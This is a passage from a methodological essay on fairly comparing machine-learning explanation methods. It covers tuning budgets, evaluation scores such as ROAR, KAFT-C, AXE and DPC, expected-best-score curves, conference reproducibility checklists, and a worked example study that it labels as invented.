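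*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) has a similar pattern. It searched three learning rates and three weight decays for each comparison method that has to be trained, but fixed the weight of one term in GNNExplainer's objective at 0.5 and PGExplainer's temperature at 0.1. Both papers mainly tuned settings that affect how well the optimiser works, and left alone at least some of the settings that define what it optimises. This is still better than running every method at its developers' recommended settings, as the benchmark in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) did with eight explainers.

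Building a comparison method takes effort before any tuning begins. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) deals with hypergraphs, where one edge can join many nodes. An earlier paper computed gradients for the nodes, so its gradient explanations could only select whole nodes. The 2024 paper computed gradients for the individual links between nodes and edges, and reports that this made its gradient method significantly more competitive, an improvement that tuning the earlier version's settings could not have achieved.

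### Equal computation for text explainers

Hase, Xie and Bansal limited the computation each method could use in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They compared LIME, integrated gradients and several search methods on six text datasets, usually allowing a total of 1,000 forward and backward passes through the model per explanation. LIME used 996 passes to produce its ranking and four to score it. Integrated gradients used 498 forward and 498 backward passes before scoring.

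Their own method, parallel local search (PLS), starts from ten random selections of words. It repeatedly swaps a selected word for an unselected one and keeps each swap that improves the score. One of their scores, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence after removing the selected words, so higher is better. They averaged it over four explanation sizes, from 5% to 50% of the words.

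Those four sizes complicate the meaning of equal computation. LIME ranks all the words once and can read off an explanation of any size. PLS has to search again for each size, so producing all four took LIME 1,000 passes and PLS 4,000. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PLS sharing 1,000 passes across the four sizes:

| Dataset | LIME | PLS, 1,000 passes per size | PLS, 1,000 passes in total |
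|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 72.8 | 54.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 56.3 | 41.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 37.7 | 25.8 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| SST-2 | 52.4 | 56.3 | 56.1 |

With the larger budget, PLS had the higher score on all six datasets, though only barely on MultiRC. With the shared budget, LIME had the higher score on three. Both budgets are defensible. The larger-budget results are relevant to a user who wants one explanation of a known size, and the shared-budget results are relevant to a user who wants to switch between sizes. Hase and colleagues leave the choice to the user, but used the larger budget for their main results because people may not always need several sizes.

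Methods given the same number of passes also took different amounts of time. On the slowest dataset, explaining 500 texts at one size took 2.5 hours with LIME, 5 with PLS, 11 with integrated gradients and 17 with Anchors, another existing method.

Tuning was less equal across methods than computation was. LIME used its package's default kernel, regularisation and sampling, and Anchors also used default parameters. For PLS, the researchers chose the number of parallel runs from four values. Gradient search, which adjusts a selection of words by gradient descent, received the most tuning. The researchers tuned its six settings one at a time, over 28 values in all.

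Gradient search nevertheless lost all 20 of the main comparisons with random search, which draws selections at random and keeps the best. Tuning effort clearly did not determine that result. It may have contributed to LIME's narrower losses, since LIME's faithfulness depended noticeably on the kernel width in the earlier film-review experiments. PLS also had an advantage unrelated to tuning, because it searches directly for selections that do well on the score used to judge it.

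### What happened when one researcher retuned everything

Adžemović's tracking experiments come closer to a controlled test. The newer of the four tracking programs appeared much better than the older ones in their published HOTA scores. Adžemović tuned all four with the same two search methods and the same cap of 100 full trials, then chose each program's better configuration on validation videos and submitted it to the official test servers.

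| Test data | Older program | Newer program | Published gap | Gap after tuning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceTrack | SORT, 47.90 | MoveSORT-KF, 53.30 | 5.40 | 1.53 |
| DanceTrack | SORT, 47.90 | SparseTrack, 55.50 | 7.60 | 4.12 |
| SportsMOT | ByteTrack, 64.10 | MoveSORT-KF, 71.00 | 6.90 | 0.10 |

Tuning raised SORT's score on DanceTrack to 54.05, above the published score of MoveSORT-KF. Anyone who compared those two numbers would have concluded that SORT, the older program, was better. When both were tuned, MoveSORT-KF kept a small lead, and all four programs ranked in the same order on DanceTrack as in the published results.

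Tuning may not account for the whole change. On the DanceTrack validation videos, the published gap between SORT and MoveSORT-KF was 5.50 points, but it was only 1.17 when Adžemović set both by hand, before any automated search. The gap may have shrunk because one person tuned both with similar care, or because both now used the same detector and output processing. The published scores came from several papers, so they can't be used to separate these explanations. Each search was also run only once, with the same cap for SORT's seven settings as for SparseTrack's 14.

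Some improvements do not come from tuning. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) let AI agents modify 20 existing scientific models. The original developers had already tuned ten of them. To check whether tuning could explain the improvements, the researchers restricted an agent to random and Bayesian search over the existing settings, with no changes to the loss or the architecture. This agent did much worse than the unrestricted agent on every benchmark.

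No equivalent test seems to exist for explainers. Such a test would take a published ranking, give every method several tuning budgets and record how the order changes. The study of tree-shaped records comes closest, but it varied only one explainer's settings. Until someone runs such a test, a lead of a few points over an untuned explainer is poor evidence of a better method. Plain gradients' lead over GNNExplainer on the tree-shaped records is more convincing, because it held against all 17 configurations.

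## Whether a method may be tuned and judged on the same score

Hase and colleagues judged parallel local search on the same score it searches to improve. Tuning an explainer on the score later used to rank it is similar, but gives less freedom to search. Researchers disagree about whether this is legitimate.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* argues that a method may be tuned and judged on the same score. If a good attribution is one with a large area under its insertion curve, then maximising that area is "a principled way of generating high-quality attributions". The paper trains a network to produce attributions. Each training step draws a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels of an image and adjusts the network so that the classifier's output for those pixels stays close to its output for the whole image. Averaged over all values of $k$, this closeness is the area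 under the insertion curve. The attributions also did well on scores not optimised in training, including one for stability under small changes to the input.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, also optimised the insertion score directly, but separately for each image and at first without any constraint. This gave the highest insertion scores on every network they tested, but the attributions were fragmented and noisy. The same optimisation could make a network predict the target class from an entirely black image.

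### Reusing the examples and reusing the score

A tuned explanation method may outscore others partly because its settings happen to suit the inputs used for tuning. Testing on held-out inputs removes this advantage. If researchers judge the method by the same score they used to tune it, some of its lead may also come from a flaw in that score. Held-out inputs don't remove this part of the lead, because the flaw affects their scores too.

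Suppose a configuration's measured score is the sum of three independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 0.03: its real quality, an advantage from a flaw in the score, and luck with the inputs. The best of 20 configurations will lead the average by about 0.097, and each part will contribute a third of that. On new inputs the luck disappears and the lead falls to 0.065, but only 0.032 of it is real quality. The rest comes from the flaw, and adding more inputs will not separate the two.

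The average drop score is computed by multiplying an image by its attribution and measuring how much confidence the model loses. An attribution of 1 for every pixel leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score of 0 on any image without explaining anything. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that a wildly incorrect attribution called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing scores.

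### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on whole photographs has not learned to classify one that is mostly black or blurred, so its output for such an image may depend on features that had little effect on the original prediction.

Zhang and McMillan tested for this by switching off channels in a late layer of the network. For each image, they switched off channels one by one, each time choosing the one whose loss most lowered the original prediction, until the predicted probability for the intact image had fallen by at least half. They then recomputed the insertion score with those channels off. The unconstrained attributions kept 79–82% of their score, so most of the high score did not depend on the channels that had supported the original prediction.

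Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value for the original image. A strict version stays closest to the original computation, and a looser one keeps more of the gain in insertion score. They report that both versions make the score depend on the original channels again.

A grid search over LIME's kernel width is much less able to exploit a network's quirks than a search that can adjust every pixel. The risk of such exploitation probably grows with the number of settings and is greatest for explainers that learn a mask.

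Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the altered images were by comparing each one's internal representation with that of the nearest training image. Deletion, unlike insertion, gets 80% of its score from a few early steps, while the image is still fairly normal. The fills that removed the most information also produced the least familiar images. For most fills, the classifier confidently predicted some class even when the fill covered the whole image.

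A generative model can produce more natural fills, but this does not help with the wolf classifier. If the explainer correctly ranks the snow first, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow, in which case the output will not fall. Picard and colleagues instead optimise a fill for each network so that the activations entering the network's last layer are close to zero. This fill balanced removing information and staying familiar better than existing fills did.

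### Fills that match the reference input

The fill can also favour explainers that represent missing features in the same way. For linear models, Picard and colleagues found that a zero fill favours integrated gradients and added noise favours the plain gradient.

The claim that the plain gradient comes first under noise holds only if the deletion score counts the size of the change in either direction. The earlier model $x_1 + 3x_2$ has output 7 for the input (4, 1). The noise in the proof lies between 0 and 1, so it adds 0.5 on average. Altering the first feature first gives average outputs of 7.5 and then 9, while the plain gradient's order gives 8.5 and then 9. The plain gradient therefore has the higher total, which is the worse deletion score. The main point still holds, because the zero fill ranks features by weight times value and the noise fill ranks them by weight alone.

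For deep networks, Picard and colleagues had to rely on experiments. In 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50, they found that deletion rankings varied with the fill while insertion rankings stayed fairly stable. On a vision transformer, with 6,000 explanations and nine fills, the insertion ranking changed somewhat too. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a steadier ranking, but the result also depended on the fill.

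If someone tunes the reference input of integrated gradients on a deletion score that fills deleted pixels with black, the search may choose a black reference because it matches the fill. Huber and colleagues' search for an occlusion colour had the same weakness. Testing on new photographs would not reveal this weakness, but testing with a different fill might.

### Retraining the model

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs by training a new one on the altered images. The researcher runs the explainer on every image in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from each, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Low accuracy suggests that the explainer found the useful pixels. When Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR in 2019, many popular explainers did no better than removing pixels at random.

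One reason to doubt such results is that ROAR can give a correct explanation a bad score. If an explainer correctly highlights the snow that the wolf classifier relies on, and the researcher removes the snow from every photograph, a new classifier trained on those photographs can learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy may then stay high, which ROAR counts against the explanation.

Cai and colleagues identify a less obvious fault, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes features from the highest attribution down, so features with large negative attributions stay in the image, even though they can be informative. Suppose wings raise a network's raw score for "kite" (the bird) from 2 to 3 and its score for "eagle" from −1 to 1. The probability of "kite" then falls from 0.95 to 0.88, so wings get a negative attribution for "kite" even though they raise its raw score.

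ROAR would remove the wings from pictures of eagles, where their attribution is positive, and leave them in pictures of kites. The new classifier could then learn that visible wings mean "kite". The resulting accuracy would count against the explainer, even though the removal created the clue.

Cai and colleagues propose several alternatives:

| Scheme | What stays in the image | What they train |
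|---|---|---|
| KEAR | Highest-ranked features | A new model from scratch |
| KAFT | Highest-ranked features | The explained model, on 20% of the training data |
| KAFT-C | Highest-ranked features | Only its final layer, on 10% of the training data |
| \|RAFT-C\| | Features with the smallest attributions, ignoring sign | Only its final layer, on 10% of the training data |

High accuracy is good in the first three and bad in the last. KAFT-C leaves the explained model's hidden layers unchanged, so its result is more informative about that model than the result of full retraining.

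The rankings changed considerably. Under ROAR, with 90% of the features removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored worse than random on all three small datasets. Integrated gradients ranked first of the three on STL10 but last on MNIST. It ranked first on all datasets under every scheme that keeps the highest-ranked features. The next table shows the area between the accuracy curves for KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| as the share of removed features increases. Higher values are better.

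| Dataset and classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet-B0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Part of the argument for the new schemes is circular. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to win, and they treat its win as a sign that the schemes work. They also remove features by setting them to their values in the reference input that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method. They defend this choice by arguing that an attribution from integrated gradients has meaning only relative to its reference input.

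The Swin transformer result is evidence that integrated gradients was not bound to win. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may cancel along the method's straight path. For $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1), with a reference input of (0, 0), both features get zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. A version of integrated gradients that adds noise along the path scored 30.1 on the same transformer.

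KAFT-C is about 100 times faster than KEAR, but tuning on it still takes a lot of computation. Explaining a tenth of ImageNet's training set, about 128,000 photographs, with LIME at 1,000 samples each takes 128 million model calls for every configuration. KAFT-C is therefore more practical for judging a few final candidates than for tuning.

### An explainer that adapts to its score

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *BEE*, made adaptation to the score part of the explainer. BEE is a relative of integrated gradients that starts from the activations in a network's last layer instead of the pixels. It draws its reference inputs from five types, such as blurred activations, uniform noise and values from training images. On 5,000 training images, it learns which types tend to produce good results on a chosen score. For each test image it then draws eight reference inputs, computes eight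 attributions and keeps the one that does best on that score:

$$m_{\text{BEE}} = \arg\max_{m} s(m).$$

Barkan and colleagues justify this by noting that nobody agrees on the right score or reference input, so an explainer should adapt to the score the user cares about. They found that the best reference varies with the score. Normal noise around the original activations won most often for insertion (41% of wins), and uniform noise won most often for deletion (51%). The same prediction can therefore get different explanations depending on whether the user chooses insertion or deletion.

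BEE beat every comparison method on all eight scores. *BEE* (2024), the longer version of the paper, has results that help to show why. These are for a ResNet101:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 39.87 | 13.49 |
| Integrated gradients on the last layer | 47.53 | 13.72 |
| BEE, best of 4 | 50.66 | 12.12 |
| BEE, best of 8 | 51.15 | 11.19 |
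| BEE, best of 64 | 53.12 | 8.47 |
| Best comparison method | 48.14 | 13.18 |

Moving to the last layer improved insertion more than adapting the reference input did. It did not improve deletion at all, so BEE's lead on that score comes from adapting the reference input and selecting among attributions. Both scores kept improving as the number of attributions to choose from increased.

Computing deletion for the predicted class requires no labels, so a user could choose the best attribution for a new photograph, as was done for each test image. The user should get similar scores, so using held-out images would not change the results much. The comparison is still unequal, because the other methods ran at their recommended settings without a choice among eight attributions.

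The result supports the claim that BEE is good at finding attributions with high scores. The larger problem is that Barkan and colleagues also describe the scores as revealing what the model actually relies on, which follows only if the scores have no exploitable flaws. They report similar trends with other fills, but it is unclear whether they ever adapted BEE to one fill and judged it with another, which would be a more informative test.

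### Two alternative scores

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a score computed by altering the input favours explainers that alter it in the same way. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* makes much the same objection.

Their alternative for tables, AXE, uses only real records. For each record, it takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the $k$ other records most similar on those features. It then uses the model's outputs for those $k$ records to predict the model's output for the original record. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. With $k = 5$, the explanations of one diabetes prediction scored 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for integrated gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the plain gradient.

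Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that base their decisions on a protected feature, such as race, but are built so that LIME or SHAP reports a harmless one. AXE gave the correct explanation a higher score than the misleading ones in all ten cases. Two scores that alter the input failed in a combined ten of 20 cases. Tuning LIME on either of those scores could therefore have favoured settings that hide the discrimination.

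AXE has a serious weakness as a tuning target, because a feature can predict the model's output without influencing it. In the wolf training photographs, the animal's species predicts the classifier's output as well as the snow does. If a table recorded both, AXE would score them equally. AXE is also coarse, since five neighbours allow only six possible values per record and the score does not account for the sizes of the attributions. The published algorithm does not exclude each record from its own neighbours, but it should. AXE seems more useful for checking settings chosen on another score than for choosing them.

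*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) keeps the removal test but adjusts it for local explainers, such as the plain gradient, which describe the effect of a small change. Suppose the output is $2x$, the input is −1 and the fill is 0. The gradient is 2, which correctly implies that raising $x$ raises the output, and replacing −1 with 0 raises it from −2 to 0. An ordinary removal test counts this rise against the gradient, because it assumes that removing a feature with a positive attribution should lower the output. In the paper's tests on linear models, the gradient did little better than random attributions, although it describes such models exactly.

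Their score, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), multiplies the change in output by two signs:

$$\text{DPC}_t = \operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta x_i)\,\Delta f_t ,$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of the feature replaced at step $t$, $\Delta x_i$ is the change in that feature and $\Delta f_t$ is the change in output. The product is positive when the output moves in the direction that the attribution predicts. In the example it is 2.

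Iselborn and colleagues computed DPC for 4,744 explanations, each from a different configuration, covering seven explainers on credit records and skin images. They used validation data to imitate how a user would choose settings. DPC took 40 model evaluations per input, while infidelity, an existing score for local explainers, took 640. DPC also uses no random sampling, which is convenient when searching for settings.

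The evidence is mixed on whether the same settings do well on both scores. A good score is low for infidelity and high for DPC, so perfect agreement would be a correlation of −1. For LIME's configurations, the correlations on the four models were −0.83, −0.64, −0.07 and 0.70. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to outliers and the narrow spread of the infidelity scores. They also point out that for each model, only 9 to 21 of the 729 or 1,536 configurations were not beaten on both scores by another configuration. But two unrelated scores would leave only about seven or eight such configurations, so these small numbers are not evidence of agreement.

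DPC is a reasonable candidate for tuning local explainers on tables, provided that the result is judged on a different score. It is less suitable for images, where Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge that it is less accurate. Integrated gradients addresses a different question, so DPC is the wrong score for choosing its reference input. The ordinary removal test suits that question better and can use the same model evaluations, but the values it substitutes for removed features may match the reference input.

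### Tuning on each score and judging on both

A researcher can check how much a result depends on the tuning score by tuning each explainer once on score A and once on score B, then judging both versions on both scores with new inputs. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| Explainer | Tuned on | Judged on A | Judged on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| X | B | 0.66 | 0.64 |
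| Y | A | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Y | B | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Only numbers in the same column can be compared, because A and B may have different scales. If the researcher had tuned and judged on A alone, X would have won by 0.80 to 0.74. Y wins the other three comparisons, including both in which the methods were tuned on one score and judged on the other.

The scores with default settings help interpret these results. Suppose X scores 0.62 on A and 0.58 on B with default settings, while Y scores 0.63 and 0.60. Tuning on A raised X's score on A by 0.18 but lowered its score on B by 0.06. It raised Y's scores on both A and B, and Y did almost as well on B as when the researcher tuned it on B. Y's improvement is therefore less likely to come from a flaw in A.

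X's results could mean that its settings exploit a flaw in A, or that A and B measure different things, such as the effect of removing a feature and the effect of changing it slightly. The table cannot show which explanation is right, but Zhang and McMillan's test of switching off channels might, as might data with a planted answer. If A has no such flaw and measures exactly what the user wants, the user should choose X.

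The score used for tuning and the score used for judging should address the same question but have different weaknesses. Insertion with a black fill and insertion with a blurred fill are a poor pair, because both depend on images unfamiliar to the model, and an explainer could exploit both. Deletion and KAFT-C are a better pair for images. For tables, a removal score and AXE would work, since AXE does not alter the records.

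The design need not require new explanations during tuning, because the researcher can compute both scores from the same attributions. Barkan and colleagues could apply it to BEE by computing the deletion score for the attributions they selected by insertion score, and the insertion score for those they selected by deletion score.

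## A procedure for comparing explainers fairly

The example study used throughout this section and all its numbers are invented. Researchers have developed NewMask, a mask-learning explainer, and want to know whether it is better than LIME and integrated gradients. They also test a random attribution. They have two image classifiers, one for photographs of leaves (64 × 64 pixels) and one for chest scans (224 × 224), each trained on 20,000 images.

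### Before the first result

The researchers record every setting in a dated file, along with its kind and either its range or the rule that sets its value. The ranges are in relative units, so the same file covers both datasets.

| Explainer | Setting | Kind | Range or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewMask | Size penalty | Question | 1–100% of the faithfulness term, measured on ten images |
| | Smoothing width | Question | 1–10% of the image's width |
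| | Learning rate, iterations | Exactness, weaker check | Values that give the lowest objective |
| LIME | Kernel width | Question | 0.5–2 times the distance of a copy with half its segments off |
| | Segments | Question | 25–200 |
| | Samples | Exactness | Double from 60 until two runs agree |
| Integrated gradients | Reference input | Question | The image itself, blurred by 2–50% of its width |
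| | Steps | Exactness | Double from 5 until the sum is within 1% |

The first step is to fix the exactness settings, checking them at the most demanding combination of values in each method's range. For LIME, that is the narrowest kernel with the most segments. The rules give 960 samples for LIME, 80 steps for integrated gradients and 230 iterations for NewMask.

The file also specifies which scores the researchers will use. They will tune on AOPC, with 39 removals and a blurred fill. They will use KAFT-C for the final comparison, a score computed after retraining only the classifier's last layer, on images that keep only the highest-ranked tenth of their pixels. Higher values are better on both scores.

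Finally, they write down a default for each method. LIME and integrated gradients have published defaults. NewMask has none, so its developers must commit to values before running it on these images. The default and tuned versions will use the same exactness settings, so any difference between them comes from the question settings.

### Fixing and counting the budget

Each explainer gets the same amount of computation, measured in passes through the classifier, with forward and backward passes counted separately. Explaining one image takes 960 passes with LIME, 460 with NewMask and 160 with integrated gradients. Computing AOPC adds 40 passes per image. The researchers tune on 100 images, so one trial takes 100,000 passes with LIME, 50,000 with NewMask and 20,000 with integrated gradients.

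They spend 2.4 million passes per explainer and dataset on a first batch of random configurations, which allows 24 trials for LIME, 48 for NewMask and 120 for integrated gradients. A second batch of 0.6 million passes adds 6, 12 and 30 trials, respectively. If the best configuration in the first batch lies in the outer tenth of a range, they extend that end by a factor of two for the second batch. Otherwise, they draw from the original range again. Every explainer gets the same total number of passes in either case.

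The default is one of the candidates, along with the random draws, so tuning can't select settings that scored worse than the default on the tuning images. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, did this for predictive models, trying the default and up to 63 random draws for each type of model. They also developed their whole procedure on half of their 4,242 families and plan to run it once on the other half after peer review. This guards against researchers adjusting the procedure itself after seeing test results, a risk that remains even with separate tuning images.

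Random attributions have no settings to tune, but the researchers put them through the same search by drawing 750 for each tuning image and treating them as 750 configurations. On the leaves, the best of these scores 0.24 on the tuning images and 0.21 on new ones, so a search of that length can gain 0.03 from luck alone.

### The table to publish

The scores below come from 1,000 test images per dataset. The accuracies are averages over five seeds. Each seed redraws LIME's samples, starts NewMask's masks from different values and retrains the classifier's last layer. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

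| | Configurations tried | Chosen values | Edge hits | Tuning passes (millions) | AOPC, default / tuned (± 0.01) | KAFT-C accuracy in %, default / tuned (± 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaves** | | | | | | |
| NewMask | 60 + default | Penalty 12%, smoothing 3% | None | 3.05 | 0.43 / 0.48 | 63 / 67 |
| LIME | 30 + default | Width 0.9, 110 segments | None | 3.10 | 0.31 / 0.43 | 55 / 66 |
| Integrated gradients | 150 + default | Blur 18% | None | 3.02 | 0.32 / 0.37 | 52 / 58 |
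| Random | 750 | None | None | 3.00 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 41 / 41 |
| **Scans** | | | | | | |
| NewMask | 60 + default | Penalty 30%, smoothing 2% | None | 3.05 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 70 / 74 |
| LIME | 30 + default | Width 2.6, 150 segments | Width, extended to 4 | 3.10 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 58 / 63 |
| Integrated gradients | 150 + default | Blur 25% | None | 3.02 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 60 / 64 |
| Random | 750 | None | None | 3.00 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 50 / 50 |

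On the leaves, NewMask leads LIME by 1 point when both are tuned. If the researchers had tuned NewMask and left LIME at its default, they would have reported 67% against 55%, a lead of 12 points. Comparing the two tuned methods on the same images gives an interval from −2 to 4 points for the difference, so the study has not shown that NewMask is better, though it could be better by a few points. NewMask still leads on AOPC, by 0.48 to 0.43, but both methods were tuned on that score, and the researchers judge them by KAFT-C.

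NewMask keeps its lead on the scans, where tuned NewMask beats tuned integrated gradients, the best comparison method, by 10 points, with an interval from 7 to 13. Even with default settings, NewMask beats tuned integrated gradients by 6 points (3 to 9), so its lead does not depend on how long the researchers searched for its settings. LIME's best width once fell at the edge of its search range, but this doesn't change the result, because the best width was well inside the range after the researchers extended it.

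Before reading either result, the researchers should check that the random attribution comes last, because some scores fail this test. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared nine explainers with three dummies: a random map, an edge filter and a bright spot in the centre of the image. On a ResNet-50, the random map ranked well on two removal scores. None of the six faithfulness scores put all three dummies near the bottom on every model and dataset. If the random attribution had come second on the leaves, the researchers would have needed another score for that classifier.

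Stassin and colleagues also recommend several fills, so a second AOPC column with a different fill would be a sensible addition to the table.

### The best score so far against the number of trials

The table gives results for one budget, but readers may have a smaller one. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed plotting the expected score of the best configuration found so far against the number of trials. In one of their examples, logistic regression classified film reviews better than a neural network for budgets of up to 10 trials, but the network was better for larger budgets.

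One batch of random trials is enough to estimate the whole curve. Suppose five trials score 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50. For a budget of one trial, the estimate is their mean, 0.35. For two trials, take all ten possible pairs. The best score is 0.50 in four of them, 0.40 in three, 0.35 in two and 0.30 in one, and the average is 0.42. The same calculation gives 0.455 for three trials, 0.48 for four and 0.50 for five. In general, with $B$ trials sorted from worst to best as $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(B)}$, the estimate for a budget of $n$ is

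$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_{(j)} .$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $n$ trials in which $v_{(j)}$ is the best. This version comes from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The original formula of Dodge and colleagues allows the same trial to appear more than once in a group, so its estimates are too low on average. In the example, the original formula gives 0.406 for two trials and 0.463 for five.

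Both formulas require independent draws from a fixed distribution, so they don't work for grid or Bayesian search. In the invented study, they apply only to the first batch, because the second batch may come from a wider range.

When trials require different amounts of computation, the horizontal axis should show computation. The next table gives the expected best AOPC on the leaf tuning images, with the number of trials in brackets.

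| Passes | NewMask | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.42 (2) | 0.29 (1) | 0.35 (5) |
| 400,000 | 0.46 (8) | 0.37 (4) | 0.37 (20) |
| 1,200,000 | 0.48 (24) | 0.42 (12) | 0.38 (60) |
| 2,400,000 | 0.49 (48) | 0.45 (24) | 0.38 (120) |

Someone who can run only one LIME trial should expect a better AOPC from integrated gradients. LIME matches integrated gradients at about 400,000 passes and does better with more.

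These curves can be badly wrong without any visible sign. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 trials from the same searches of two text classifiers, and the second classifier eventually overtook the first in only one of the samples. Bootstrapping, the usual way to get an interval by resampling the data, does not solve the problem. In simulations with 50 trials, Tang and colleagues found that bootstrapped 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time once the budget reached 20. A resample can't contain a score higher than the best one observed, but the true curve depends on such scores.

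Lourie and colleagues calculate a valid band instead. They put upper and lower limits on the whole of $F(y)$, the probability that one random configuration scores at most $y$. They then raise both limits to the power $k$, which gives limits for the best score among $k$ configurations, and read the median off each. They tentatively grade the evidence for a difference by comparing the methods' bands and estimated curves over a substantial part of the plot. The evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap.

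At 80% confidence, such bands need about $6.25k$ trials to give an upper limit for the first $k$. The 24 LIME trials in the invented study therefore give an upper limit only for budgets up to about four trials. Since all the explainers had the same computation, the upper limit ends at the same point for each, $2{,}400{,}000 / 6.25 = 384{,}000$ passes. LIME overtakes integrated gradients at about that point, so this batch can't rule out that integrated gradients would do as well as LIME at larger budgets.

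The curve also depends on the search range. A narrow range around good values makes any method look easy to tune, so the plot should include the ranges searched.

### What conferences require

Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 language-processing papers from 2018 and found that 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the search bounds. Conferences have since added questions about these details. By 2021, ACL, a large language-processing conference, was using its *Reproducibility Checklist* to ask for the bounds of each hyperparameter and the exact number of runs.

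The table compares the rules of three general AI conferences: AAAI's checklist for its January 2026 meeting (AAAI, 2025), IJCAI's 2026 *Reproducibility* page, and NeurIPS's 2026 checklist.

| | AAAI | IJCAI | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values tried | Number and range for each hyperparameter, and the selection criterion | The same, but only for the top rating, "convincing" | How the authors chose the hyperparameters |
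| Final values | For each model or algorithm | For each model or algorithm | Those needed to understand the results |
| Variation | Number of runs, spread, significance tests | Not in the checklist | Error bars or similar, with their source |
| Computation | Hardware and software | Hardware, if running time is critical | Cost of each run, the total, and whether unreported experiments took more |
| Comparison methods | Final values | Final values | Scripts that reproduce their results |

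The rules also differ in how strict they are. For its 2027 conference, AAAI required authors to upload a completed checklist. Reviewers see the checklist, and reproducibility is a factor in the decision. A promise to release code after acceptance does not count as evidence. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist but accepts a "no" answer if the authors justify it. Its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* remind reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. IJCAI, whose 2025 rules had the same items on hyperparameters, does not require authors to submit the form.

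So the rules cover comparison methods, but mainly their final values and code. None of the three calls for tuning comparison methods, giving them a similar budget or reporting separately how much tuning each method received. If the researchers had given NewMask 60 trials and run LIME only at its default, they could have disclosed this, answered "yes" to every question about hyperparameters and still published the 12-point lead on leaves. The checklists would at least have given readers a way to notice the problem. A reviewer who wants more has to ask for it, and the most useful thing to request is probably the number of configurations tried for each method.

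### When the full procedure takes too much computation

In the invented study, tuning takes less compute than KAFT-C, which requires explanations of 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images. For LIME, with two configurations and five seeds, these explanations take $2 \times 5 \times 3{,}000 \times 960 = 28.8$ million passes per dataset, more than nine times as many as tuning. Using three seeds instead of five would save 11.5 million passes, nearly four times as many as LIME's search takes.

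The researchers can save more by first comparing NewMask's default with tuned versions of the other methods. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, giving the winner a bigger budget would not change the conclusion. On the scans, NewMask's default scores 70% against 64% and 63% for the tuned methods, so the researchers can skip NewMask's 60 trials. On the leaves, it scores 63% against LIME's 66%, so they would have to tune NewMask as well. The shortcut is valid only if NewMask's default was set before its first run on these datasets, because otherwise the developers have already tuned it by hand.

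They can also run fewer trials. In the GNNExplainer grid described earlier, trying five randomly drawn configurations gave most of the improvement that trying all 17 did. If even five trials per method are too many, dropping comparison methods, starting with the one least likely to perform best, is better than leaving every method untuned.

When two scores rank explainers almost identically, computing both adds little. Stassin and colleagues found this on ImageNet for two robustness scores, which measure the average and the maximum change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Computing the average-change score for one explainer took about 22 hours on a graphics card.

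The dated file, the separate test images and the count of configurations add almost no work, and the random attribution adds little if the researchers skip its search. If they can't tune LIME at all, they can still publish the comparison, but they can claim only that NewMask at its default beats LIME at its default on these two classifiers.
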